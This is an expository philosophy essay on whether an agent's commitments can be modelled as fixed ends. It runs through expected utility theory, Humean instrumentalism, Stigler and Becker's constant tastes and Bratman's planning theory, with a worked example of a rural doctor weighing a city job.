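# Whether an agent's commitments can be treated as fixed ends in formal models of practical reason

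## What it means for an end to be fixed

Practical reason is the capacity to work out, by reflection, what to do. Practical reasoning changes a person's intentions, whereas theoretical reasoning changes her beliefs (Wallace and Kiesewetter, *Practical Reason*, 2024). In the standard formal models of practical reasoning that economists and philosophers have built, the modeller writes down what the agent ultimately wants and what she believes about her circumstances, then derives which action she should choose. A fixed-ends model is one in which what the agent ultimately wants is an input that the derivation does not alter.

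People acquire their ultimate aims at some point, though, and sometimes lose them. They commit to a career, a cause or another person, often after long thought, and years later some of them revise or abandon the commitment. Whether a model can treat a commitment as a fixed end depends partly on what a commitment is and partly on what "fixed" means, since the word covers several claims that are easily confused.

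### Ends, means and commitments

An end is something an agent aims to bring about or to do. The word sometimes refers to an action, such as lighting a room, and sometimes to a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Instrumental Rationality*, 2013). A final end is one that the agent pursues at least partly for its own sake. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, gives the example of a man who wakes up wanting to go for a two-mile run. If he wants to run just to be out running, the run is a final end. If he runs in order to be healthy, it is an instrumental end. He may also want some aerobic exercise, in which case the run is itself the exercise rather than a cause of it. The run can be several of these at once, since he may love running and also want to be healthy.

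A means is whatever helps to bring an end about. It may cause the end, as flicking a switch causes the room to light up. Playing one measure of a sonata is a constitutive means, because it is part of playing the sonata. Philosophers also count as means the steps that satisfy a precondition, such as registering for a conference one wants to attend, and those that keep an obstacle away. A means need not guarantee its end, and most of the means people take give it only some chance of coming about.

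Wanting an end is different from intending it. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, describes someone who would like to see a film tonight and knows that the local cinema is showing it, but spends the evening with a novel. Nothing is wrong with her desire, because wanting to do something doesn't mean having decided to do it. If she had intended to see the film, she would normally at least have tried to get to the cinema. An intention is the state of having decided to do something. It normally lasts until the act, and it prompts planning, which Bratman (1987) made the basis of a theory.

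Intentions are also subject to a standard of consistency. A person is instrumentally incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and refuses to intend that means. On a widely discussed reading, the fault lies in the combination of attitudes, so she can correct it either by intending the means or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes, by giving up the end.

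A commitment is a settled stance that an agent adopts by decision and lets guide her later choices. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state it is. Alonso thinks it is more robust than an intention, and he argues from an example. A man is doodling in a café for no particular reason. Almost anything would make him stop, such as seeing a neighbour he would like to talk to. Then a neighbour he cannot stand walks in, and he keeps doodling to avoid being noticed. When his wife suggests leaving to run an errand, he asks her to wait, though a minute earlier he would have got up at once. He now has a reason to doodle, and it protects his intention against some competing reasons. For Alonso, a commitment is an intention strengthened by endorsement in this way, and its distinguishing feature is that it tends to persist despite some good new reasons to do something else.

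### The standard model of a choice

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, represents a choice by listing the acts open to the agent, the states of the world that she cannot control, and the outcome that each act has in each state. A probability measures how likely she thinks each state is. A utility function assigns numbers to the outcomes, representing how she ranks them and how strongly. The expected utility of an act A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

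EU(A) = Σ p(S) · u(outcome of A in S), summed over the states S

According to the theory, an agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility. Thoma's *Decision Theory* applies this rule to her choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Living on the boat therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying in her home town has utility 100 whether or not the boat is seaworthy, so under the rule she should choose the boat.

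The numbers come from preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the method with a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four conditions. She must be able to compare any two lotteries, and her preferences must not be circular. They also must not jump suddenly as probabilities change, or depend on whatever two lotteries have in common. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

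Suppose Ines, a doctor, has committed herself to a rural clinic, and a city hospital offers her a post. She cares about whether the clinic will be open in five years. The outcome where it is open has utility 10, and the outcome where it is closed has utility 0. She thinks the chance that it will be open is 0.8 if she stays and 0.5 if she leaves.

Her case does not quite fit the formula as it stands. The obvious states are "clinic open" and "clinic closed", but the formula gives each state a single probability, and Ines's own choice changes how likely these two are. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory deals with this by making the probabilities conditional on the act:

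EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O), summed over the outcomes O

Staying then scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and leaving scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Leonard Savage's older theory requires states whose probability does not depend on the act, and one can find some by describing how the clinic would respond to her choice. (This assumes that her leaving could never be what saves it.)

| State | Probability | If Ines stays | If Ines leaves |
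|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic survives with or without her | 0.5 | open, 10 | open, 10 |
| The clinic survives only with her | 0.3 | open, 10 | closed, 0 |
| The clinic closes with or without her | 0.2 | closed, 0 | closed, 0 |
| Expected utility | | 8 | 5 |

The two routes give the same answer, and changing the scale doesn't alter it. If an open clinic counts as 5 and a closed one as 1, staying scores 4.2 and leaving scores 3.

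The example is deliberately simple. Thoma cites a rule of James Joyce's on how finely to describe outcomes: if the agent would prefer an outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it, the description has left something out. Two outcomes are enough for Ines only if nothing else at stake matters to her. Suppose she would also enjoy the city, and this adds to the score for leaving. If it adds more than 3, the model favours the hospital even though the clinic counts for as much as before, so an end that the model holds fixed can still be outweighed. The calculation also treats staying as a causal means, valuable for what it does to the clinic's chances. If Ines committed herself to serving the clinic in person, staying would be a constitutive means, and the table would omit what she loses by leaving.

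Her commitment appears in the table only as the gap between 10 and 0. A doctor who had made no commitment and merely liked the place a great deal could have the same numbers.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

Someone who calls Ines's end fixed might mean any of the following:

- The end is constant within one decision. The same utilities, 10 and 0, score both staying and leaving.
- The end is constant over time. Next year, and in five years, Ines will still prefer an open clinic to a closed one, and just as strongly.
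- The end is not open to rational criticism. Nobody, Ines included, could show that she makes a mistake of reason in caring about the clinic for its own sake.
- The end is not within her power to give up. Ines could not stop caring about the clinic even if she decided that she should.

The calculation requires Ines's utilities to stay constant within the decision, since the 8 and the 5 are comparable only because they come from one scale. If a modeller scored staying by the utilities she has while working at the clinic, and leaving by those she would have after a year in the city, we could not infer from the larger number that she preferred that option at either time. But this is a condition on one calculation, and each of the other three claims goes well beyond it.

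The formula does not require Ines's utilities to stay constant over time. Even if in three years she will no longer care whether the clinic is open, staying still scores 8 today and leaving scores 5. Wallace and Kiesewetter distinguish two ways of choosing which desires to hold fixed when maximising. The more common way uses the agent's preferences at the time of deliberation. The other uses all her preferences over time, so that she accepts some frustration now for greater satisfaction later. On this second approach, the desires held fixed for a single decision include some that have not yet arisen and others that will later disappear.

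Ines could also change course without changing her end. If she learned that the clinic's chances were 0.5 whatever she did, both acts would score 5, and she might well take the city post while still wanting the clinic to survive. Her beliefs would have changed but not her ranking of outcomes. Or she might value the clinic purely as a means to the health of the people in the valley and lose interest when a better hospital opened next door, replacing the means but keeping her end. The example is meant to raise the hard case, in which the clinic is a final end for Ines and her ranking itself changes with no new information to account for it.

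Holding an end constant in a model does not by itself shield it from criticism. Expected utility theory does not specify which ends to have. Thoma concludes that, for people who think some ends are irrational in themselves, the theory is at best an incomplete account of practical rationality. These people can accept the theory's calculations and still criticize the ends used in them. Others exempt ends from criticism altogether, and Schmidtz identifies the extra step they take. They start from the claim that rational choice involves finding effective means to one's ends and infer that it involves nothing more, which requires a separate argument.

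Many who favour maximising screen the agent's desires first. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a popular proposal that counts only the desires an agent would keep if she were well informed and thinking calmly. Suppose that Ines is devoted to the clinic because she falsely believes that her grandmother founded it. If she would lose that devotion on learning the truth, the proposal excludes it from the calculation and holds her remaining desires constant. This filter is mild because it tests her desires only against facts and calm thought. A filter that removed even well-informed desires for objectionable things would rely on a standard for judging ends that does not come from the agent's own desires.

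The claim about power is psychological, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it its best-known illustration. Martin Luther declared that he could do no other. Frankfurt, in a passage quoted in *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, observes that Luther was able to do otherwise and lacked "not the power to forbear, but the will." Ines may likewise be physically able to sign the city contract but unable to bring herself to do it. Frankfurt also argued that people need such limits because without them the will would be too empty to be autonomous, a claim that *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes. Whoever is right, staying scores 8 whether or not Ines could give up her devotion.

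An end can be open to criticism even if the agent cannot give it up. An alcoholic, for example, may wish he did not want to drink. Taking the city post would not by itself mean giving up the end, since Ines could leave and spend the next five years hoping that the clinic survives.

### Where the disagreement lies

Philosophers have defended four main views of how a commitment like Ines's relates to a fixed end. The first descends from David Hume's doctrine that reason serves desire. On this view, reasoning starts from ends and cannot establish which ends to have, so the model represents her commitment as a utility or as an item on a list of ends. Bratman's work supports another view, on which commitments are plans. Ines treats the question of where to work as closed and reopens it only when something gives her a reason to.

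Other philosophers hold that people can reason about ends themselves, despite Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means. *Ends in deliberation* (1994) defends this possibility, and *Rational Deliberation of Ends* proposes making an end more specific in whatever way fits best with one's other ends. Ines might work out, for example, whether the clinic needs a resident doctor to count as "open" or whether a nurse with a good telephone line is enough. The remaining view denies that a commitment is a goal. It may be a limit on choice, so that Ines does not count leaving among her options and never gives it a score. Or it may be a source of reasons, as Chang (2013) argues in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* for the commitments that people make in love. If Chang's account extends to clinics, Ines's commitment gives her new reasons to stay.

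These views differ on four questions. If Ines simply drops the clinic, has she been irrational? Does she have reason now to protect her devotion, say by declining a month's trial at the city hospital that might weaken it? If she expects to care less in three years, should she act today on her current ranking or on the one she expects to have then? And can a model that takes her utility function as an input represent the change in her, or can it only be restarted afterwards with a new function?

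## The case for taking ends as given

Hume wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." By "passions" he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger. He gave two arguments for this claim.

One argument, from Hume, is that reason alone cannot motivate action. He held that reason traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The result guides his payment, but it would not motivate him if he had no use for it. Learning that one thing causes another likewise does not motivate us if we care about neither. Hume inferred that reason cannot oppose a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can restrain an impulse, and reason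 produces none.

Hume's other argument is that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world and so can't misrepresent it. Being angry, he thought, is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so anger cannot contradict the facts. People call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work, but in both cases the mistake is in the judgment. Where there is no such mistake, Hume held, it is not contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

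The claim allows desires to change. If I want a fruit because I think it tastes excellent, and you convince me that it doesn't, I stop wanting it. Hume also thought people can act on calm feelings. Benevolence and kindness to children are often so calm that people mistake them for reason. He would probably have counted Ines's steady devotion to her clinic among these feelings, even though it felt to her like a conclusion she had reached.

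Hume also did not say that people ought to satisfy their desires. He listed choosing one's own total ruin among the things that are not contrary to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore doubts that he held the theory now called Humean, on which a person ought to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest desires. Several commentators read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, though others dispute this. In an example from John Broome, a guest in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the open window is his only way out, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. The guest has no false belief, so on Hume's account nothing he does is irrational. A theory of rational choice has to add a norm about taking the means to one's ends, and what gives that norm its authority is a further question.

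### Fehige's instrumentalism

Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defends a view that includes such a norm. Instrumentalism is the doctrine that a choice of means can be more or less rational but that ends cannot, except where attaining one's ends is itself at stake. For Fehige, a person desires something, roughly, if she would be pleased to picture it fully and vividly, in a cool hour and without the influence of drugs or moods. She need not be thinking of it now, since a plumber busy with a dripping tap still cares about his children. She also need not expect any pleasure from it, since someone can be pleased by the thought of flowers growing on his grave.

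Fehige then argues from welfare to rationality. He holds that nothing makes a person's life go better unless she gets something out of it, which leaves pleasure and satisfied desire as the candidates. Pleasure can't be the only one, because connecting people to a pleasure machine for life would do them no good if they had vehemently refused it beforehand. And if a writer struggles through her last months to finish a book she wants people to read, whoever throws the typescript away after her death has harmed her, although she feels nothing. On Fehige's account of desire, people always desire their own pleasure, so he can reduce welfare to the satisfaction of desires. Most of us think it irrational to pass up what one believes to be best for oneself. It follows that the rational act is the one that a person believes will best satisfy her desires.

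The argument's weak point is the move from "a good life must matter to the person living it" to "whatever matters to her is good for her". Two people might have equally strong and equally satisfied desires, though one runs a clinic and the other counts blades of grass. Fehige accepts that the grass-counter has no rational grounds to want anything else. Readers who think she is missing something will reject the claim that welfare is just satisfied desire, and so will reject the argument that depends on it.

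By taking desires as given, Fehige means that rational criticism cannot remove all the weight of a desire that a person really has. She may still have reason to change her desires. Someone who wants her desires satisfied has a stake in which desires she has, so she will try to lose a craving for cigarettes or a hopeless love. If Ines's clinic were certain to close, she would have a reason to cultivate a devotion to something achievable. She would not have a reason to keep switching, because new projects need new skills, friends and tools, and giving up old ones hurts.

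### What the representation theorem proves

Decision theory can do without Fehige's claims about desire and welfare. It starts from an agent's preferences and asks when numbers can stand in for them. Write L ≽ M for "the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M", and L ≻ M for "she likes L more". The four conditions mentioned earlier are then:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
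- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then she likes some mixture of L and N more than M, and some other mixture of them less than M.
- Independence: for any lottery N and any probability p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that

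L ≽ M if and only if Σ p_L(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_M(o) · u(o), summed over the outcomes o

where p_L(o) is the probability that L gives to o. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), a computer-checked version of the proof, confirms that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

Ines's case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose there is a third outcome, in which the city hospital takes over the clinic as a branch, and she ranks it between an open clinic and a closed one. By continuity, she likes the takeover exactly as much as some gamble between an open clinic and a closed one. If that gamble has a 0.6 chance of an open clinic, and "open" has utility 10 and "closed" has utility 0, then the takeover has utility 6. Now suppose she has an even chance of "open" and "takeover". By independence, she can replace the takeover with the equivalent gamble without liking the lottery any less.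 She then has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance of an open clinic, which has utility 8. This matches the expected utility of the original lottery, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces in this way to some chance of an open clinic, and she prefers the larger chance.

The theorem's four conditions don't restrict how Ines came to rank an open clinic above a closed one. She may have reached that ranking through years of reflection or because of a head injury. A property developer who wanted the clinic closed could meet the conditions as well as she does.

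The conditions also apply only to preferences that an agent has at the same time. In a standard argument for transitivity, someone trades A for B and B for C, and then pays to trade C for A. She ends up with A again, but with less money. Whether a trader can exploit an agent whose preferences change between trades is a separate question. If Ines ranks "open" above "closed" this year and reverses the ranking next year, she can satisfy all four conditions in both years.

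### Constant tastes and changing behaviour

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as constant over time. The title is the maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. On the usual reading, an economic explanation ends when it reaches a difference in tastes, and the economist hands the problem to a psychologist. Stigler and Becker preferred to read the maxim as meaning that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people, so there is no more point in arguing about them than about the Rocky Mountains. On this reading, the economist has to keep looking until she finds a change in prices or incomes that explains the change in behaviour.

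To make this plausible they had to widen the notion of a price. People, they suggested, don't ultimately want the goods they buy. They want things that they produce for themselves out of those goods, using time and skill. A household therefore maximizes

U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(purchases, time, skills, other inputs)

The function U stays the same throughout. No shop sells the Zs, but each has a "shadow price", the money and time it takes the household to produce one more unit.

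Their main example answers a remark by the economist Alfred Marshall, who had observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker let utility depend on music appreciation, M, and on everything else, Z. At age j,

Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ) and Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

where t is the time spent on music, S is skill in appreciating it and E is education. Past listening builds skill, and skill makes each hour of listening yield more. The shadow price of appreciation is

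πⱼ = w / MPⱼ − Aⱼ

where w is the value of an hour, MPⱼ is the extra appreciation that another hour yields, and Aⱼ is the value of the time that today's listening will save later on. Leave Aⱼ aside and suppose that an hour is worth $20. For a beginner who gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, a unit costs $20. Once she has learned to get four units from an hour, it costs $5. She now consumes more appreciation for the same reason that people buy more of anything that has become cheaper. Marshall saw a changed taste where Stigler and Becker see a lower price.

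The model has consequences that would be hard to guess from the words "her taste for music grew". More appreciation need not mean more hours of listening, because each hour now yields more. Her hours rise only if her demand for appreciation responds strongly enough to the fall in its price. Taking heroin, by contrast, reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria, so the price of euphoria rises and he consumes less of it. If his demand for euphoria is unresponsive to price, he takes more and more heroin to obtain less and less euphoria. A tax should then barely reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good but greatly reduce their use of a beneficially addictive one. Stigler and Becker treat custom in a similar way. Older people may have the same preferences as the young, but they adapt less to a permanent change in their surroundings because their skills suit the old surroundings and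 they have fewer years in which to profit from new skills.

This model can represent something like a commitment as a stock of skill that is useful in one place. After two years Ines knows the valley's families and their medical histories, and an hour of her work does more good there than it would in the city, so her attachment should grow even if her tastes stay the same. But those tastes are for what she produces at the clinic, such as healthy neighbours or a sense of being useful, and the clinic itself is only an input. If the clinic is a final end for her, the modeller has to list its survival among the Zs, and the model then cannot help explain why she might stop wanting it to survive.

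### Ines leaves in year three

Suppose that in her third year Ines takes the city post and tells a friend that she no longer much cares what happens to the clinic. Rosenberg (2009) observes in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* that tastes and expectations together determine choice. We therefore cannot tell from her leaving alone which of them has changed. Someone who wants to keep Ines's utility function constant can redescribe the case in several ways.

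She may have come to believe that the clinic's chances are much the same with or without her, so that even a mild liking for the city is enough to make her choose it. On this account, she was wrong to tell her friend that she had stopped caring, because she still cares but no longer thinks she can help. Good evidence that the clinic's chances still depend on her as much as before should make her choose the clinic again.

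Or the clinic may have been a means to a deeper end. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to good health in the valley and 0 to poor health. At first she thinks good health has a probability of 0.9 if the clinic is open and 0.3 if it is closed, so an open clinic is worth 9 and a closed one 3. Then a new road puts the city hospital twenty minutes away, and the probability of good health without the clinic rises to 0.85. Keeping the clinic open now adds 0.5 instead of 6, though she values good health as much as before. If a landslide closed the road, she should care about the clinic again.

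Her preference may also have been conditional all along. Perhaps she wanted the clinic to stay open only while the old teacher who founded it was alive, and he died that winter. Her utility function would then always have depended on both the clinic and the teacher, and would have assigned the same utility to an open and a closed clinic once he was dead. Fehige interprets an example of John McDowell's in this way. A man seems to want to tell the truth, realizes that this would betray a friend's secret, and finds that he no longer wants to. McDowell thinks the realization silenced his desire, while Fehige thinks the man only ever wanted to tell the truth in ways that betray nobody.

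Fehige extends the treatment to Henry Richardson's example of a politician who plans to win votes by being seen to help the homeless. Thinking about their condition appals the politician, and he comes to want to help them whether or not he is elected. Richardson concludes that deliberation gave the politician a new final end, while Fehige concludes that he discovered one he already had. Critics may suspect Fehige of hiding the rational criticism of ends inside his definition of an end. He replies that if merely grasping what something involves could remove a person's desire for it, she never desired that thing. This reply works for people who have not yet looked closely at what they want, but Ines had worked at the clinic for two years and knew what it involved. If the thought of it pleased her then and no longer does, she had the desire and lost it, and Fehige's theory allows him to agree.

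### Whether redescription is empty

Critics object that the exercise is worthless because some redescription is always available. Callahan (2001), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an article on Stigler and Becker's paper, points out that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed. But a modeller can always avoid saying so by writing the moment of choice into the description of each outcome. She assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent chose at that moment and 0 to whatever he rejected, and presents the result as a single utility function that never changed. The recipe works for Ines if she leaves in year three, but it would have worked equally well if she had left in year two or stayed until she retired, so we learn nothing about her from it.

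The same difficulty arises for preferences at a single time. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and C and A by beauty, and ends up with circular preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome responds that if the comparison affects how she sees a car, the description of the option should include that comparison. But if "B as compared with A" and "B as compared with C" always count as different options, no buyer could violate transitivity. Joyce's rule that a description must include every circumstance the agent cares about tends to make descriptions finer and sets no limit on how fine they can become.

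Stigler and Becker anticipated part of the objection. They call their hypothesis trivial, in that it merely tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. They also argue that the charge of emptiness applies to their opponents, since an economist who may assume a change of taste whenever she needs one can explain anything too. Explanations based on prices and incomes are easier to refute. If a good becomes more expensive, people should buy less of it, and an explanation by price fails if they don't.

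This is a fair defence of the music model, because Stigler and Becker limited what the utility function could contain and then derived results about hours and taxes that could turn out false. However, their paper does not test those results against data, and some of the things that its households are supposed to produce are hard to observe apart from the behaviour they explain. To account for fashion, for instance, the paper introduces a commodity called "style", which Stigler and Becker admit sounds somewhat circular. They recommended the assumption that tastes are constant for its results, and did not claim to have proved it. Those results give economists a reason to look hard for a changed price before they settle for a changed taste, though there may not be a changed price in every case.

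A redescription of Ines's case is likewise informative only if the modeller decides in advance what may count as an outcome, such as the clinic's survival in each year, the valley's health, and Ines's income and hours, and then looks at more than the one choice she wants to explain. Suppose the modeller proposes that Ines always valued the clinic being open in years one and two, and never valued its being open after that. This fits her departure, but it also implies that in her first year Ines would not have given up a cent to keep the clinic open in year four. If in fact she put part of her salary into a trust for that purpose, and in year three tried to get the money back to spend on a flat, the proposal is false. The modeller could still save it by treating the year-four clinic as Ines saw it in year one and as she saw it in year three as different outcomes, but then she is back to using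 a method that can fit any choice. If Ines's beliefs and circumstances don't explain the reversal either, the natural conclusion is that her ranking changed, and only a model that allows for such changes could describe it.

### Which senses of "fixed" the view supports

The representation theorem solidly supports holding ends constant within one decision. An agent whose preferences are coherent at the time of choice can score all her options on a single scale.

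The case for constancy over time is much weaker. Hume's arguments and the theorem are compatible with an agent who wants something new every year, and Fehige sometimes recommends a change. Only Stigler and Becker assume that tastes last, and they do so as a research policy. The tastes they have in mind are usually more basic than a commitment to a particular clinic.

Whether ends are exempt from rational criticism depends on how much one accepts from Hume or Fehige. If reason only detects truth and falsehood, as Hume thought, then ends are exempt, but so is the man singing on the windowsill, whom most instrumentalists want to be able to criticize. Fehige can criticize him and still exempt ends, but he must hold that a person's welfare consists in getting whatever she wants. None of these writers tries to show that people cannot give up their ends, and Fehige's advice to cultivate desires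 that one can satisfy would be pointless if they couldn't.

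## The case for commitments as plans that stay open to reconsideration

If Ines, a doctor, followed the expected-utility rule strictly, she would have to recalculate whenever her information changed. Each time a hospital advertised a post, she would compare it with the clinic as though she had never decided anything. People rarely live like this, and Bratman (1987) argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that they would do worse if they tried. On his planning theory, Ines's commitment is a plan.

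Philosophers had often explained intention through belief and desire. On this account, a man raises his arm intending to hail a cab if he wants a cab, believes that raising his arm will get him one, and moves because of that desire and belief. The explanation fits Ines less well in the spring before she moves to the valley, when she already intends to start at the clinic in September but isn't yet doing anything about it. Bratman begins with intentions like hers and asks what difference they make before it is time to act.

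### What a plan does

Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, finds three such differences in the 1987 book. Ines's intention will control her conduct, so when September arrives she will normally set off without deciding again. Until then, the intention resists reconsideration. It also gives her further problems to reason about, since she now has to find a house and arrange for a colleague to take over her current patients.

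Bratman calls plans "intentions writ large." They are usually partial. Ines can settle on the clinic in spring and leave the choice of house until summer, when she will know which ones are free. But her plans have to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and she has to decide on the means by the time she needs them.

The demand for consistency allows a plan to screen out options. In his 1992 paper *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives the example of getting from a hotel to the airport on a Sunday evening. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

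Bratman assumes in this paper that practical rationality is fundamentally about satisfying rational desires, which puts him close to the instrumentalists. He thinks Ines's plan has authority because people who make plans and mostly keep to them satisfy more of their desires in the long run. He doesn't think deciding on the clinic gives her an extra reason of the same kind as her desires, since people might then be able to create reasons from nothing.

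Agents plan ahead partly because deliberation takes time, and the moment of action is often a bad time for it. If Ines thinks the move through in spring, she can act in September on better reasoning than she could manage while packing. She also has to coordinate with other people and with her later self. The clinic's nurse can arrange her leave around Ines's arrival only if she can count on it.

### Which job offers get a hearing

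In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents with limited computing time. A filter checks each new option against the agent's existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation, and incompatible ones normally drop out. A second component, the filter override, lists conditions under which an incompatible option goes on to deliberation anyway. The agent then weighs the option against the plan, and may still keep the plan.

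Their example is a robot that goes to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display. If it finds that somebody has turned the contrast down, it should reconsider, because turning the contrast up is far easier. If it finds that the old tube is repairable, comparing repair with replacement may take more time than the small saving is worth. If there is a slightly better spare tube in the room, the robot may do well to ignore it and get on to the next job, even though it would have chosen that tube had it compared the two.

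Nobody could build an override that got every such case right. To open deliberation only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, the override would have to predict the outcome, and then the agent could skip deliberation and simply adopt the new option. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, stresses that the check must also cost less than deliberation, or it saves nothing. He proposes that an incompatible option should trigger reconsideration if it is much better than the current plan in at least one respect that the agent can judge almost for free:

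dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ, for at least one such respect i

Here dᵢ scores an option in respect i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that respect. Suppose Ines's threshold for salary is $40,000 more than the clinic pays. She throws away a letter offering $15,000 more but considers one offering $60,000 more, though she may still turn it down. The rule can lead her to reconsider when she shouldn't, or not to reconsider when she should. For example, a post that was slightly better than the clinic in ten respects might be much better overall and never cross a threshold.

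### When it is rational not to reconsider

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given one's current beliefs. If an intention were only that, Ines would have no reason to stand by hers once the beliefs behind it had changed. Bratman thinks that whether she should reconsider depends on what has changed. She has no need to if she learns that the valley is prettier than she thought, but she must if she learns that the clinic has closed, because she can't rationally intend to work where she believes she cannot. The cases in between are harder, such as when she learns that the pay is lower than she expected or hears of another post.

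If she reconsidered her intention in such a case, she might keep it or change it. Even a change for the better may not justify the effort of reconsidering. Suppose that looking properly into an offer reduces Ines's utility by 1 unit, because it takes time and unsettles her other plans. If an offer is better than the clinic by 0.5 units, she does better to ignore it, even though she would accept it if she looked into it. Bratman thus distinguishes what it is reasonable to do given an earlier decision from what it would be reasonable to choose from scratch.

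Ines usually can't tell which kind of case she is in without doing the thinking she hopes to avoid. She relies on habits of noticing some things and passing over others, so Bratman assesses those habits. A habit of reconsideration is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on satisfying her desires is good enough. Not reconsidering in a particular case is reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit.

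Suppose ten offers reach Ines in a typical year, and one of them would be better than the clinic by 6. Looking into all ten would gain her 6 but lose her 10, leaving her 4 worse off. If she looks into only the three that pay most, and these include the good one in two years out of three, she gains 4 a year on average and loses 3, leaving her 1 better off. In the third year she misses an offer she would have liked to take. On Bratman's account, it was still reasonable for her to ignore it, because her habit of looking into only the best-paid offers serves her better than looking into all of them or none.

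The habit also makes other people more willing to rely on her. People are more willing to cross town for lunch with someone who is known to keep appointments, and a nurse might move to the valley because Ines is known to stay put. An author who knows that she will not drop a book at the first difficulty can also justify the early sacrifices to herself. Acting on a plan can also create reasons to continue, which Bratman calls a snowball effect. After a year, Ines has a house in the valley and patients who trust her.

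How readily an agent should reconsider its plans depends on how fast circumstances change. Cariani describes simulations by Kinny and Georgeff in which an agent moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes that appear and vanish. Agents that reconsidered only after filling their chosen hole did better when the grid changed slowly. When it changed very fast, agents that reconsidered at every step did best.

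Makowski argues that a good planner needs "plasticity", a readiness to substitute other steps or even another goal, and he thinks Bratman paid too little attention to it. He describes a businessman who prepares his company for a merger without considering alternatives, then takes heavy losses when the other firm withdraws. He also notes that Bratman deliberately set aside cases in which people drop an intention without reconsidering it, as when someone drops a plan to play bridge because an earthquake starts. This is a real gap, though the two-tier account already implies that a habit suited to a quiet valley may be a bad one in a war zone.

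### The charge of rule worship

J. J. C. Smart had raised a well-known objection to moral theories with the same structure. Rule utilitarians choose rules for their consequences but judge acts by the rules. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has good consequences, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good than keeping it. Smart called keeping the promise anyway "superstitious rule-worship", because the only case for the rule was its consequences.

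Ines might face a similar charge. She has a sensible habit of ignoring letters from the city, but one arrives with an offer that she can see at once would be worth the upheaval. If she values the habit only for its results, she seems to have no reason to follow it here.

Bratman answers by restricting his account. Once it is obvious to Ines that reconsidering would be worthwhile, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgment, she is obliged to reconsider, just as she would be if the clinic had closed. Her habits determine the answer only when she does not stop to deliberate and the answer isn't obvious. He adds this restriction rather than claiming that any good habit already contains an exception for obvious cases, because an agent might sometimes get better results from a habit without one.

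Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice seems to use that possibility. On this theory, an agent may stick to a plan even when she would now prefer to drop it. Bratman read him as holding that if a policy has good results over a range of cases, the agent should follow it in all of them. DeHelian and McClennen reject this reading in *Planning and the stability of intention* and offer another view of planning, which they think also reduces Smart's problem and is compatible with Bratman's central claims about plans. In McClennen's version, a plan governs a later choice if the agent can defend it from the standpoints of both planning and choosing. In September, Ines would then ask both which job looks better from now on and whether, as she now judges it, she gains from being able to coordinate her choices over time.

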